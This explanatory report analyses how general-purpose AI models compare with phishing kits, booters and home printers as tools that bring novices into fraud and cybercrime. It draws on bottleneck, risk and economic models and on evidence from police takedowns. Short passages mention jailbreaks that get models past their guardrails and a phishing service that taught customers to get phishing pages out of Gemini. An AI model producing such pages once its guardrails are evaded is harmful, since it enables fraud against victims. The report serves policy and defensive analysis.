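# How General-Purpose AI Models Change Who Commits Fraud, Forgery and Cybercrime

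## How does a general-purpose model differ from a tool built for crime?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text and code, that people use for ordinary work such as drafting letters, translating documents and writing software. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products of this kind. The same abilities are useful in crime, because fraudsters need letters, often in a language they do not speak, and people who break into computers need working code.

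Criminals had tools long before they had AI models, and most were for sale. A bespoke tool is a product built for one kind of crime. The standard example is the phishing kit. Phishing means tricking people into giving up passwords or card numbers by posing as someone they trust, such as a bank or employer. A kit supplies fake login pages and software that collects what victims type into them. Another example is the "booter", a service that knocks a website offline for a fee.

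The people at issue are mostly would-be misusers, who are willing to commit a harmful act but have not done so because they lack the skill, tools, opportunity or nerve. Many are novices, with no training in the task. Researchers use the word "uplift" for how much better a person does with an AI model than without it.

Nearly everyone who rents a phishing kit intends to phish, whereas only a tiny share of chatbot users misuse the chatbot. This difference matters a good deal to anyone trying to find the misusers.

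### From lone hackers to rented crime

How much uplift a model can give novices depends on what they could already do without one, which in much of cybercrime is quite a lot. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), a study of underground forums, traces a history in three stages.

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a small number of fairly skilled people met on bulletin boards, built their own tools and tried to break into corporate and government networks, often successfully. Attacks were rare, and each took a lot of skill and could do a lot of damage.

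The early World Wide Web then brought in more newcomers, who ran tools that other people had written and that they barely understood. Hackers called them script kiddies, or "skids". Some went on to learn the craft, and Hughes and colleagues compare the arrangement to apprentices around a small core of masters.

The third stage began because criminal tools were hard to use. A second market appeared in helping buyers set them up and run them, and sellers found it more profitable to package the tool with the help and charge for the result. This is cybercrime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of ready-made criminal tools and labour to customers who could not build the tools themselves. Since the 2000s, the steps of a single crime have split into separate trades. One group breaks into systems and sells the access, another rents out networks of hijacked computers, and low-paid staff with almost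 no technical skill run some of the infrastructure.

That third stage was under way when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and it is still thriving. *Microsoft disrupts phishing network behind more than a billion scam messages* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a marketplace called YAM Store that sold three phishing kits. The people behind those kits helped customers send over a billion emails and text messages, aimed at more than 75,000 organisations, between January and October 2026. One kit held more than 2,335 templates tailored to over 139 countries. A novice with a few hundred dollars therefore did not need an AI model to write a convincing fake login page in Japanese. It is fairer to compare a novice who has a chatbot with one who has a rented kit, because a comparison with a novice who has nothing will overstate the uplift.

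### Four tools compared

The term "AI model" covers several kinds of product. A hosted chatbot runs on its developer's computers and answers questions. An agent carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and run it without the developer seeing how it is used. These categories overlap, since an agent can run on either a hosted or an open-weight model.

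| | Phishing kit | Hosted chatbot | Agent | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range of uses | One crime, sometimes one brand of account | Anything that text, code or images help with | The same, plus doing the work on a computer | Depends on the software around it |
| Price | Roughly $88 a week at the low end; $600 to $1,500 for a more advanced kit | Free, or a modest monthly fee | Monthly fee or payment by use; long jobs add up | Free download, but the hardware costs money |
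| Where people get it | Telegram, criminal marketplaces | The developer's website or app | The developer's website or ordinary coding software | Public download sites |
| Skill still needed | Choosing targets, sending the bait, turning stolen data into money | Knowing what to ask, spotting errors, carrying out each step | Setting the goal and checking the work | Installation, then as for a chatbot or agent |
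| Who can see the use | The seller, and police who seize the seller's servers | The developer | The developer, if the model is hosted | The user, and any firm renting out the computer |
| Is having it suspicious? | Yes, and often a crime if the holder means to use it | No | No | No |

Kit prices vary widely. SC Media's *EvilTokens phishing service scales attacks 1,380% with AI integration* (2026) reports prices of $600 to $1,500 for one subscription service, which advertises openly on Telegram. Two minor news sites, TechDefused and Wirebyte, report a price of $88 for a Chinese service called Outsider Enterprise, but that figure is less certain.

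What the customer gets for the money is narrow but finished. Tycoon 2FA, for example, intercepts a victim's login session while it is happening, which defeats the extra security code that many accounts require. Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption* (2026) calls it a "subscription-based toolkit". The customer does not have to understand session interception at all. A chatbot could explain the technique, guardrails permitting, but the user would still have to build the thing, host it and keep it running. (Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests.)

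Agents narrow that gap. As Hughes and colleagues explain, an agentic coding tool has two parts: a model trained to produce instructions such as "write this file" or "read that one" alongside its usual text, and software that carries out those instructions and returns the results to the model. Because the two run in a loop, the program can try something, hit an error and try again. With a plain chatbot, the user has to do all of that by copying and pasting, which is where someone who cannot read code gets stuck.

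Open-weight models are more private than hosted ones but less convenient. Hughes and colleagues found that by late 2024 most jailbreaks, tricks that get a model past its guardrails, worked on hosted models for only a few days to a week. A downloaded model never changes, so a jailbreak that works on it once keeps working. But the forum users in their data, which ends in December 2025, complained that the models they could run themselves were slow, demanding on hardware and much less useful. The strongest open-weight models generally need far more memory than a home computer has, so a novice has to choose between a weaker model at home and a stronger one on rented machines.

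A kit built for crime offers its customers limited secrecy. German and American authorities dismantled a phishing service called Kratos in July 2026, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions. More than 1,800 criminal subscribers had rented it, according to Trend Micro's *Law Enforcement Takes Down Kratos/Sneaky2FA Phishing Service, With an Assist From TrendAI*. German police said the seized servers could help identify those customers, the cybersecurity news site teiss reported. A kit's seller keeps records because it is running a business, and one raid can expose the whole customer list. A chatbot's developer also keeps records, but its criminal users are mixed in with a vast number of people doing homework and office work.

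The law makes a similar distinction. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime (2001) calls for its members to outlaw making, selling or obtaining programs "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers, when the person intends that use. This covers a password-harvesting kit but not a general-purpose chatbot. Some national laws are broader. England's Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to possess any article for use in fraud. That could in principle include a downloaded AI model, but the prosecutor would have to prove that its owner intended to use it for fraud.

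The two kinds of tool have begun to merge. Sellers on criminal forums have offered "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime. Hughes and colleagues reproduce a post in which the apparent developers of one much-publicised example admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot running on a freely available model. The post said anyone could get the same results from a jailbroken ChatGPT. Meanwhile, the kits have incorporated AI. Outsider Enterprise used it to create phishing websites, according to ThaiCERT's *FBI Partners with Private Sector to Disrupt Large-Scale AI-Powered Phishing Platform* (2026). TechDefused adds that the service gave customers a tutorial on how to get a phishing page out of Gemini. If so, those customers were partly paying to learn how to use a mainstream product.

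### Help matters only at the bottleneck

A crime takes several steps, and a tool that makes one of them easier may do very little for the crime as a whole. The defence company Lockheed Martin's widely used model of a cyberattack has seven stages. The attacker researches the target, prepares a weapon such as a malicious file, delivers it, exploits a flaw to run it, installs malware that stays on the system, sets up remote control, and carries out the goal, such as stealing or encrypting data. For-profit criminals must then cash out by turning stolen data, access or credit into money they can spend. Hughes and colleagues count cashing out, along with administration and customer management, among the "boring" jobs that keep many criminal businesses small.

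The bottleneck in a crime is the step that limits how much of it happens, however easy the other steps become. In a hypothetical fraud that takes 100 hours of work, writing emails takes 5 hours and moving the money takes 60. An AI model that writes all the emails saves 5 hours, while one that halves the work of moving the money saves 30.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, developed a method for testing models around this idea. The team, at Google DeepMind, studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, picked seven typical kinds of attack, and used incident records and expert interviews to find the stages of each that take a lot of resources. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) reports their working rule that a step is a bottleneck if it takes at least 10% of the attack's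 total resources, so one attack can have several bottlenecks. Rodriguez and colleagues worry most that AI could sharply reduce the resources needed for stages that used to keep amateurs out, such as finding a software flaw that nobody else knows about, which can take an expert months.

The same pattern holds for probabilities as for hours. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an attacker must succeed at every required step, so the chance of overall success is the product of each step's chance, given that the previous step worked. Suppose three steps have chances of 90%, 90% and 5%. The attack then succeeds about 4% of the time. Making the first step certain raises that to 4.5%, while doubling the last step's chance to 10% raises it to about 8%.

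In Murray and colleagues' model, an attacker can try several methods for some steps and needs only one to work. If two independent methods each succeed 90% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 99%. So even an AI model that writes excellent phishing pages adds little for someone who already has a kit full of them. Treating each step as a complete success or failure is a simplification, as they acknowledge, because real attackers can partly succeed and still do damage.

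### From willingness to harm

People may also pass through stages, from being willing to commit a crime to being able to, then active, then successful, and at some point caught. Many drop out along the way. Almost any adult is able to write a threatening letter, but very few do. Someone who tries a scam for a weekend and earns nothing has been active but not successful.

An AI model could change the numbers at any of these stages, and a rise at one may not necessarily lead to a rise at the next. The evidence for each stage also differs. Forum posts are mostly evidence of willingness, or just curiosity. Experiments with beginners measure ability, reported losses reflect success, and arrests count only the people who were caught.

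SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, turns part of this sequence into arithmetic. Its risk models use four factors:

expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* separates the number of attackers from how often each one attacks, instead of combining them into a single attack frequency, because AI might affect them for different reasons. It could draw in more people by making attacks more attractive, or let the same people attack more often by making each attack faster. Rodriguez and colleagues make a related distinction between capability uplift, where AI improves skills and so lets more people launch sophisticated attacks, and throughput uplift, where it increases the scale and speed of attacks. Throughput matters most for a scalable attack, one whose cost hardly rises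 with the number of people targeted.

In an invented example, 10,000 actors each make 10 attempts a year, with a 1% chance of success and $1,000 of damage per success. That gives 100,000 attempts, 1,000 successes and $1 million of harm. If the number of actors doubles and the success rate halves, there are 200,000 attempts but still 1,000 successes and $1 million of harm. Defenders then have twice as many attempts to stop and police have twice as many suspects, while the average loss caused by each offender falls from $100 to $50 a year.

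The success rate in that formula is an average, so it can fall while total harm rises if less skilled people join. Suppose the original 10,000 keep their 1% success rate and 10,000 less skilled newcomers succeed 0.5% of the time. The average falls to 0.75%, which looks like a decline in skill, but harm rises by half, to $1.5 million.

The formula accounts for detection only through its other factors. Spotting an attack in time lowers its chance of success, and an arrest afterwards removes an actor from the next year's count or deters a few others. Because the formula multiplies its four factors, it also magnifies errors. If each factor could be twice its estimated value, the true product could be sixteen times the estimate. SaferAI's researchers therefore ask experts for ranges and run many simulations with values drawn from them, once for a scenario where attackers get no real help from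 AI and again for scenarios where they do.

### A scale for attackers

An "actor" in that formula could be a teenager or an intelligence agency, so the models also need a way to grade attackers. Murray and colleagues borrow a five-level scale of operational capacity, or OC, from RAND, an American research organisation. It first appeared in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues on how AI companies can stop thieves from copying their models. A later RAND report, on protecting those companies' research secrets, reprints the definitions:

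| Level | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise and no existing infrastructure | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional with their own infrastructure | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals with major infrastructure | Several months | Up to $1 million |
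| OC4, standard operations by leading state-level teams | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Each level includes everything the levels below it can do. Combining money, expertise, staff and access into one number loses information, which RAND accepts in exchange for a rough comparison. OC3 differs from the other levels because it also includes disgruntled employees, who may have little money or hacking skill but already have insider access.

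The scale grades operations, which depend on more than a person's skill. An experienced hacker who sends the same crude phishing message to everyone is running an OC1 operation. To apply the scale to people, Murray and colleagues treat an OC3 actor, for example, as someone who can manage operations up to OC3. Their nine attack scenarios range from phishing at OC1, through ransomware (locking a victim's files and demanding payment) at OC3, to state espionage at OC5.

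Most would-be misusers of a chatbot presumably belong at OC1, a level the rental market had blurred before AI arrived. The cheapest EvilTokens subscription fits within an OC1 budget of $1,000 and comes with infrastructure that an OC1 attacker by definition lacks. AI models could blur the levels further by supplying labour and expertise, which the higher levels measure in headcount. Murray and colleagues looked for this effect by pairing some of their scenarios to see whether AI brings better-defended targets within reach of attackers who would otherwise have left them alone. One pair sends the same OC3 ransomware crew against a small company and then a large one, and another sends an OC4 team against a small and a large infrastructure site.

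## What happened when earlier tools for crime became cheap and easy to use?

Home printers, published software flaws, booters and phishing kits each let people commit a crime they could not have managed before. The surviving records measure different things, such as the dollar value of fake notes, the number of attacks or the number of paying customers. They rarely show how many people were new to crime, so researchers usually have to infer that number.

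### Banknotes and the home printer

Making a passable fake dollar bill used to take a printing press and someone who knew how to run it. In the 1990s, scanners, colour printers and image-editing software became common in homes and offices. In 1995, fewer than 20% of the counterfeiting operations that US authorities shut down used digital methods. By fiscal year 2001, 93% did, according to the National Research Council's *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), which takes both figures from a Treasury report to Congress.

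Those percentages would have risen even if the same counterfeiters had simply swapped their presses for printers. But the council also describes a new kind of offender, the "opportunist", as one of five classes:

| Class | Typical person | Main tools | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | An unusually motivated individual | Scissors, glue and drawing skill | Very small |
| Opportunist | A young adult working alone | Home office equipment | A few notes at a time |
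| Petty criminal | Someone of any age who means to do it repeatedly | The same equipment, plus better paper and inks | Small to moderate, often over years |
| Professional criminal | A trained printer, often in a group | Offset presses and high-end ink-jet printers | Large |
| State-sponsored | A member of a large organisation | The same processes that governments use | Large |

The National Research Council says that counterfeiters it classes as opportunists caused the largest increase in fake $20 notes passed in the United States. Its earlier report, *Is That Real?* (2006), called them "hobbyists". Their median age was perhaps 18. They used equipment bought for legitimate purposes and learned from internet searches, whereas earlier counterfeiters had learned from engravers and press operators.

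Some opportunists printed their notes on only one side of the paper, while others spent hours correcting colours and imitating security features with craft supplies. Shops and banks caught the vast majority of the notes at or near the point of sale, and few were passed twice.

Although ink-jet counterfeits were poor in quality, they made up $29.2 million of the $56.2 million in fake notes passed inside the United States in fiscal 2005, according to the Secret Service. Professionals using foreign offset presses accounted for another $21.2 million and remained the main source of fake $100 notes.

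Small producers were harder to stop in advance. According to the same figures, the authorities seized about 79% of the counterfeit money from domestic offset presses, by value, before anyone could spend it, but only about 18% of the money from ink-jet printers. This is probably because a press run leaves a stockpile to find, whereas an opportunist prints a few notes as needed.

The notes were still hard to spend. A home printer could copy the picture on a banknote, but not the feel of the paper or the watermark, and the opportunist or a friend usually had to risk handing each note to a cashier in person. The Secret Service reported a conviction rate above 90%, and the council thought that publicising it might deter young people.

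The government also redesigned its notes, and the council credits the new designs and steady enforcement with keeping professional counterfeiting low. Manufacturers made some colour copiers that recognise parts of a banknote's design and shut down, and most colour copiers print an invisible code that identifies the machine, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Counterfeit Currency, Technology and the Manufacture*. It is unclear how much these measures reduced amateur counterfeiting. Ink-jet notes were still the largest category in 2005, ten years after the shift to digital methods began.

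### Software flaws after they become public

Knowledge can also become easier to get. A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw that has not been publicly disclosed, so only people who have found the flaw or bought information about it can use it. Once someone publishes the flaw, anyone can read about it.

*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitraș, 2013) studied this change by searching records of when and where malicious files known to exploit particular flaws had appeared on computers around the world. It found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. Attackers used the flaws in secret for 312 days on average, and in some cases for as long as two and a half years. The volume of attacks grew after disclosure.

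The growth probably came both from less skilled attackers using newly public information and from the original attackers hurrying to use the flaw before everyone fixed it. This method tracks files rather than people, so it cannot show how much each group contributed.

After a flaw is published, someone still has to write a program that reliably exploits it, which attackers seem to do only occasionally. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (2018) cites an estimate that about 15% of disclosed flaws are ever exploited, with a lower share for recent ones. Attackers used even zero-days very unevenly. In one set of about twenty, two accounted for millions of attacks, while most accounted for a few dozen each. Attackers also kept using the same exploits for up to two or three years before replacing them on a large scale.

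A software update that removes the flaw protects against skilled and unskilled attackers alike, but only on machines whose owners install it. Publishing a flaw therefore helps defenders as well as attackers, unlike renting out a phishing kit.

### Knocking websites offline for a fee

Researchers have studied booters more closely than any of the other tools. A booter is a website that sells distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic. Customers open an account and order attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month, according to *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019). A database leaked from one booter, vDOS, in 2016 listed tens of thousands of users and more than 150,000 attacks.

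Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing the Aftermath* that police believe most users of booters, services that knock targets offline for a fee, are minors. Some teenagers used them to disrupt online school exams, and other users wanted to throw opponents out of online games. Many wrongly thought using a booter was legal. Users also took few precautions to hide their identity. When police seized a group of booters in 2022 and 2023, the researchers logged visits to the seized web addresses. Only about 2% of sessions came through a public proxy, which hides the visitor's own internet address, and none came through Tor, a network designed for anonymity.

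The attacks these customers bought were fairly weak. They usually lasted 5 to 10 minutes and could cut off a home connection or an unprotected server. Major sites could generally withstand them, since many use filtering services such as Cloudflare that discard the malicious traffic.

Collier and colleagues' record of attacks begins in 2014, when booters were already on sale, so it cannot show how many attacks there were before booters existed. In the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, the number of attacks stayed flat until the start of 2017, then climbed steadily through 2018. Low prices alone cannot explain that timing. Most of the growth came from one technique that turns a small amount of traffic into a large amount, so booters may have improved.

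Collier and colleagues then adjusted the number of attacks for the season and the upward trend, looked for sudden drops, and matched these to events. Vu and colleagues used a similar method for later takedowns.

| Event | Date | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section | October 2016 | Down 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
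| British court sentences a man over vDOS | December 2017 | Down 24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the biggest booter | April 2018 | Down 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| US court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, amid other disruptions | October 2018 | Down 40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests | December 2018 | Down 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
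| Police seize 49 domains | December 2022 | Down 20–40% | At most about 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Police seize 13 more domains | May 2023 | No clear change | None | Vu and colleagues |

The longest-lasting effect came when a forum closed the section where sellers advertised, after a phone call between its owner and an FBI agent. This did not require sending anyone to prison. Court cases had no consistent effect across countries, and the large drop in attacks in October 2018 coincided with other disruptions. The Webstresser takedown backfired in the Netherlands, where attacks more than doubled, probably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

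The estimates for December 2018 are also uncertain. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) measured traffic at a major internet exchange and two internet providers, and found only a temporary reduction, smaller than the one in the table. Collier and colleagues suggest the difference may be because the study covered only a few months and so could not adjust for seasonal variation.

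#### Warning off new customers

Some of the best evidence about newcomers comes from an advertising campaign. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in Britain searched for booters. The adverts warned that booter attacks are illegal. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues.

During 2017, the trend in attacks had a slope of 3.2 for British targets and 5.3 for American ones. While the adverts ran, the British slope fell to roughly zero and the American slope rose to 6.8. Attacks on British targets began growing again a few months after the campaign ended. Because this was not a randomised trial, something else could have held down the British numbers, but the United States is a reasonable comparison because the two countries shared a language and many online communities.

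Collier and colleagues conclude that the adverts deterred new users, and that the growth, at least in Britain, had come from new users rather than from existing users becoming more active. They think the adverts worked by undermining a widespread belief that booting was harmless and effectively legal, and doubt that they worked by making people calculate their chances of arrest. If they are right, a warning would be less effective against a crime that everyone already knows is serious.

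Later campaigns had less striking results. *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven ad campaigns that European police ran in 2021 and 2022. Vu and colleagues describe the short-term effects as mixed.

Small inconveniences also put customers off. Switching to Bitcoin would have been easy for a determined attacker, but when PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the vDOS customers who had been paying through PayPal made the switch, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite.

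#### What the global takedowns achieved

The operation that began in December 2022 went much further than earlier ones. Police seized the domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. Twenty-five of the booters came back, typically within a day. The NCA also set up fake booters, partly to make customers wonder whether the next one they found was real. These sites let people register and then told them they had been dealing with the police.

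Vu and colleagues found that the booters that returned got 80–90% less traffic at their new web addresses than they had before. About three quarters of the IP addresses that visited the seized sites went to only one of them, so many customers may not have known where else to go. Yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. New booters may have taken over, or the remaining customers may have found other services or methods. The police may not have caused all of the original drop, since attacks sometimes dip around Christmas.

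By May 2023 the operators were better prepared. All 11 booters seized that month returned, half of them within 42 hours. But since the researchers' work five years earlier, HackForums users had mostly stopped claiming that booting was legal, and more of them expected arrests.

Police have continued to act against booters, which sell DDoS attacks. In April 2026 they sent over 75,000 warning emails and letters to identified users, according to a Europol statement quoted in Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). The databases they had seized held 3 million accounts, although one person can open several. In September 2026 American authorities seized NightmareStresser, which had already lost a domain in 2022, as Greig (2026) reports in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*. Customers had used it for hundreds of thousands of actual or attempted attacks since 2022, according to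 the prosecutors' statement in Alaska Native News' *FBI Seizes DDoS-for-Hire Domains as Part of Continuing District of Alaska Crackdown* (2026). The prosecutors say booters are still spreading because they are so easy to start using.

The number of DDoS attacks was nevertheless falling by then, partly because of policing, according to *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026). But the attacks had become more intense, as attackers used very large networks of hijacked devices and cloud servers. Vu and colleagues had argued that turning DDoS from a mass market into a problem of skilled individuals would itself be a success. That change might also leave the police with more capable opponents.

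### LabHost and its customers

LabHost was a phishing service that opened in 2021. By the start of 2024 it had 2,000 paying users, who had created more than 40,000 fraudulent sites, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Law enforcement infiltrates fraud platform used by thousands of criminals worldwide* (2024). Customers who wanted to target victims internationally paid £200 to £300 a month. Europol's *Organised crime online* reports over 10,000 users, perhaps because it includes people who registered without paying.

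Many LabHost subscribers lacked technical skills, according to the BBC's *Mastermind of 'one-stop shop' fraud website with one million victims jailed* (2025). They needed few because LabHost supplied copies of bank, government and delivery company pages, and a tool called LabRat that let them watch and control an attack as it happened. LabHost's creator, Zak Coyne, also gave subscribers technical support over an encrypted messaging service. It is unclear how many subscribers were new to fraud and how many had moved from another phishing kit.

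The service was effective, unlike the teenagers' banknotes. It collected 480,000 card numbers, 64,000 PINs and more than a million passwords. Just under 70,000 people in Britain entered their details on one of its sites. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Man who created ‘one-stop shop for phishing’ jailed* (2025) reports at least a million victims in 91 countries, with losses of over £32 million in Britain and at least £100 million worldwide.

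Victims' losses of £100 million average £50,000 per user if LabHost had 2,000 paying users, or £10,000 using Europol's figure of 10,000 users. The users probably included a few very active fraudsters and many who achieved little, and some of the money may have gone to people who bought the stolen data. LabHost took in just under £1 million, about £1 for every £100 that victims lost.

Subscribers still had to turn the stolen details into money. Some sold the data to other criminals. Others used it to sound convincing on the phone and persuade victims to transfer money themselves. However good their copy of a bank's website was, these subscribers had to make the call and have an account to receive the money.

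Police began investigating in June 2022. In April 2024, officers in Britain and abroad searched more than 70 addresses and arrested 37 people over four days, and police seized the service. From its records, they could see what each customer had paid, how many sites they had used and how much data they had received. Police sent 800 users a message setting out what police knew about them. According to the BBC, each received a tailored video. Police also used the records to identify victims and warn up to 25,000 of them in Britain.

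Coyne went to prison for eight and a half years, and the seized server data helped convict him. But the 37 people arrested made up less than 2% of the paying users, even if all of them were customers. Some other users remained under investigation. The trade also continued after LabHost closed. Users of YAM Store's kits sent a billion messages in 2026.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In each case the new tool or information removed one difficulty but left another. Opportunists could print counterfeit notes but still had to get them past a cashier, and LabHost's customers could collect passwords but still had to get the money out. This fits the idea of a bottleneck, but LabHost still had a million victims, so the remaining difficulty does not necessarily keep the harm small.

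The quality of newcomers' work depended on how much of the skilled work the tool did for them. Many of the banknotes that opportunists printed were bad, because the results depended on the maker's patience and eye for detail. LabHost's phishing pages looked professional whoever rented them, because a skilled person had already made them. A chatbot is somewhat more like the printer, since the user has to know what to ask for and notice mistakes. An agent that finishes a task on its own is closer to LabHost, so it could give a novice much better results.

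Evidence from booter services suggests that casual offenders are relatively easy to deter, and that a warning or the loss of a payment method can be enough. Committed offenders find another supplier, and they may account for much of the harm. Something similar could happen when an AI company refuses a request or closes an account, though a refusal is only a small obstacle if the user can easily switch to another chatbot.

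Booters and general-purpose models are less similar in other ways. A booter can only knock targets offline, so customers couldn't use their subscription for other crimes, such as forging documents. When police closed a booter, its customers had to find another or give up. Someone who fails at one crime with a general-purpose model can use it to try a different crime the same day.

Police could also shut down booters and LabHost, but seizing a popular chatbot's servers would cut off millions of innocent people, and police cannot recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The adverts would be harder to repeat, because someone searching for ChatGPT is probably less likely to become an offender than someone searching for a booter.

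The home printer is the earlier tool most like an AI model, because it was also an ordinary product with mostly innocent users and no criminal seller to arrest. Manufacturers could build a safeguard against counterfeiting into copiers because a banknote has a fixed design that a machine can recognise, and hardly anyone has a good reason to copy one realistically. Most fraud has no equivalent mark for an AI model to detect. A request for a polite email asking a customer to update their payment details could come from a thief or from the company's billing department.

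## If fraud becomes cheaper, do more people commit it and steal more?

Cheap tools brought new people into counterfeiting and into knocking websites offline. Such tools don't necessarily raise the total amount stolen, because fraudsters compete for the same victims. Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio made this argument about phishing long before today's chatbots.

### Phishing as overfishing

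In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) doubted press reports from the 2000s that phishing was easy money. Phishing took only basic computer skills, and one phisher in the news had bought all the software he needed for $60. If work that required so little skill paid as well as surgery, more people would take it up until earnings fell.

They borrowed a model from the economics of fishing, which has four parts:

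- X is the pool of money that phishers could steal. It is smaller than the total in all online accounts, because some users are too wary to be fooled and some banks restrict transfers.
- E is the total effort of all phishers, measured in hours, for example.
- H(E) is the harvest, the amount phishers can keep stealing year after year at that level of effort.
- a is the cost of one unit of effort. It includes what the phisher could have earned doing something else, which is probably the largest part.

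The pool of money that phishers can take, X, refills over time up to a limit, and phishing drains it. If f(X) is the refill rate and H is the rate at which phishers harvest money, then dX/dt = f(X) − mH. The factor m is at least 1 because someone who loses a dollar to phishing tends to guard their remaining dollars more carefully. The harvest is sustainable when the pool refills as fast as it drains, so that H = f(X)/m. This sustainable harvest rises from zero as phishing effort increases, peaks, and then falls toward zero as phishers deplete the pool.

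Nobody controls entry into phishing, so people keep joining as long as the average return, H(E)/E, is higher than a. Entry stops when H(E)/E = a. At that point the total take equals the total cost, and the average phisher earns no more than they could have earned elsewhere. A single boss in charge of all phishing would keep total effort below that level to protect the profits.

If a better tool cuts the cost of a unit of effort, the first people to use it make a profit. This attracts others, and effort rises until the average return falls to the new, lower cost. Herley and Florêncio believed phishing had already passed the level of effort at which the total stolen peaks, so the extra effort would reduce that total. In Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, Herley said phishing pays like other low-skill jobs.

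### It depends how crowded the trade is

To test this claim, suppose the total return from effort E follows an invented curve, H(E) = E(100 − E), which peaks at 2,500 when E is 50. The average return per unit of effort is 100 − E, so people enter until it falls to a, at E = 100 − a.

| | Cost per unit of effort | Total effort | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded trade, before | 40 | 60 | 2,400 |
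| Crowded trade, after | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Uncrowded trade, before | 70 | 30 | 2,100 |
| Uncrowded trade, after | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

In both cases, the cost falls by 20 and effort rises by 20. The amount stolen falls by a third in the crowded trade, as Herley and Florêncio predicted, but rises by about a fifth in the uncrowded one.

They considered whether phishing might still be on the rising part of the curve, but argued that a trade cannot settle there because newcomers would keep finding it profitable. They allowed two exceptions, when something keeps newcomers out and when the total cost at the peak would exceed the total take. The second exception is broader than they suggested, and in the example it covers every cost above 50. Newcomers respond to the average return, which falls from the start, so they can stop entering while the total take is still growing.

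Only evidence can show whether a type of fraud is so crowded that new fraudsters reduce the total stolen. There was some evidence that phishing was this crowded in 2008, as the research firm Gartner estimated that 66% of people had already received a phishing email. A fraud that takes hours of skilled conversation with each victim could easily be uncrowded enough that new fraudsters would increase the total.

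The model also measures effort, which is different from the number of people. Suppose each of 60 phishers in the crowded trade supplies one unit of effort, and could earn 40 in an ordinary job. There are two ways the cost of a unit could fall to 20:

- A tool makes phishing easy enough for people whose best alternative pays only 20. Effort rises to 80, which takes 80 people, each stealing 20.
- A tool lets each phisher do twice as much in the same time. Effort still rises to 80, but that now takes only 40 people, each stealing 40.

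The total stolen is 1,600 in both cases, but the number of offenders rises by a third in the first and falls by a third in the second. An AI model could help novices commit fraud and, at the same time, let experienced fraudsters commit more of it. Rodriguez and colleagues drew the same distinction between capability and throughput for cyberattacks.

AI might also change the curve itself. A fraudster who uses it to write well in Japanese can reach people they couldn't before, which enlarges the pool. If the curve in the example became E(140 − E) while the cost fell from 40 to 20, effort would double to 120 and the total stolen would stay at 2,400. Better defences would shrink the pool.

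### Why people stay in a trade that doesn't pay

In the model, people leave when they could do better elsewhere. Herley and Florêncio thought many phishers would stay anyway. One of their two reasons was that phishers gamble like prospectors in a gold rush, each hoping for a return far above the average. More than 100,000 people set out for the Klondike within six months of news of the gold reaching Seattle in 1897, and the gold was mostly gone by the summer of 1899.

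The other reason is that phishers know their own income but not anyone else's. A phisher who earns little and reads about teenagers making thousands of dollars a day may conclude that their own methods are wrong. Exaggerated reports of victims' losses keep attracting recruits, and if enough of them work at a loss while they learn, phishers as a group could lose money.

Experienced phishers can profit from these hopes by selling newcomers tools and services for more than the newcomers will earn with them. The forum sellers who marketed a freely available model as a criminal chatbot fit this pattern. LabHost fits it less well, because its fees were so small compared with victims' losses that the average customer probably made a profit.

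Herley and Florêncio also estimated American phishing losses themselves. They assumed that 0.37% of 165 million web users typed a password into a phishing site each year, that half of those users had their accounts compromised, and that each of these victims lost $200. This gives $61 million a year, about one-fiftieth of Gartner's figure. That would be about $540 for each of the 113,000 participants other researchers had counted in one underground market.

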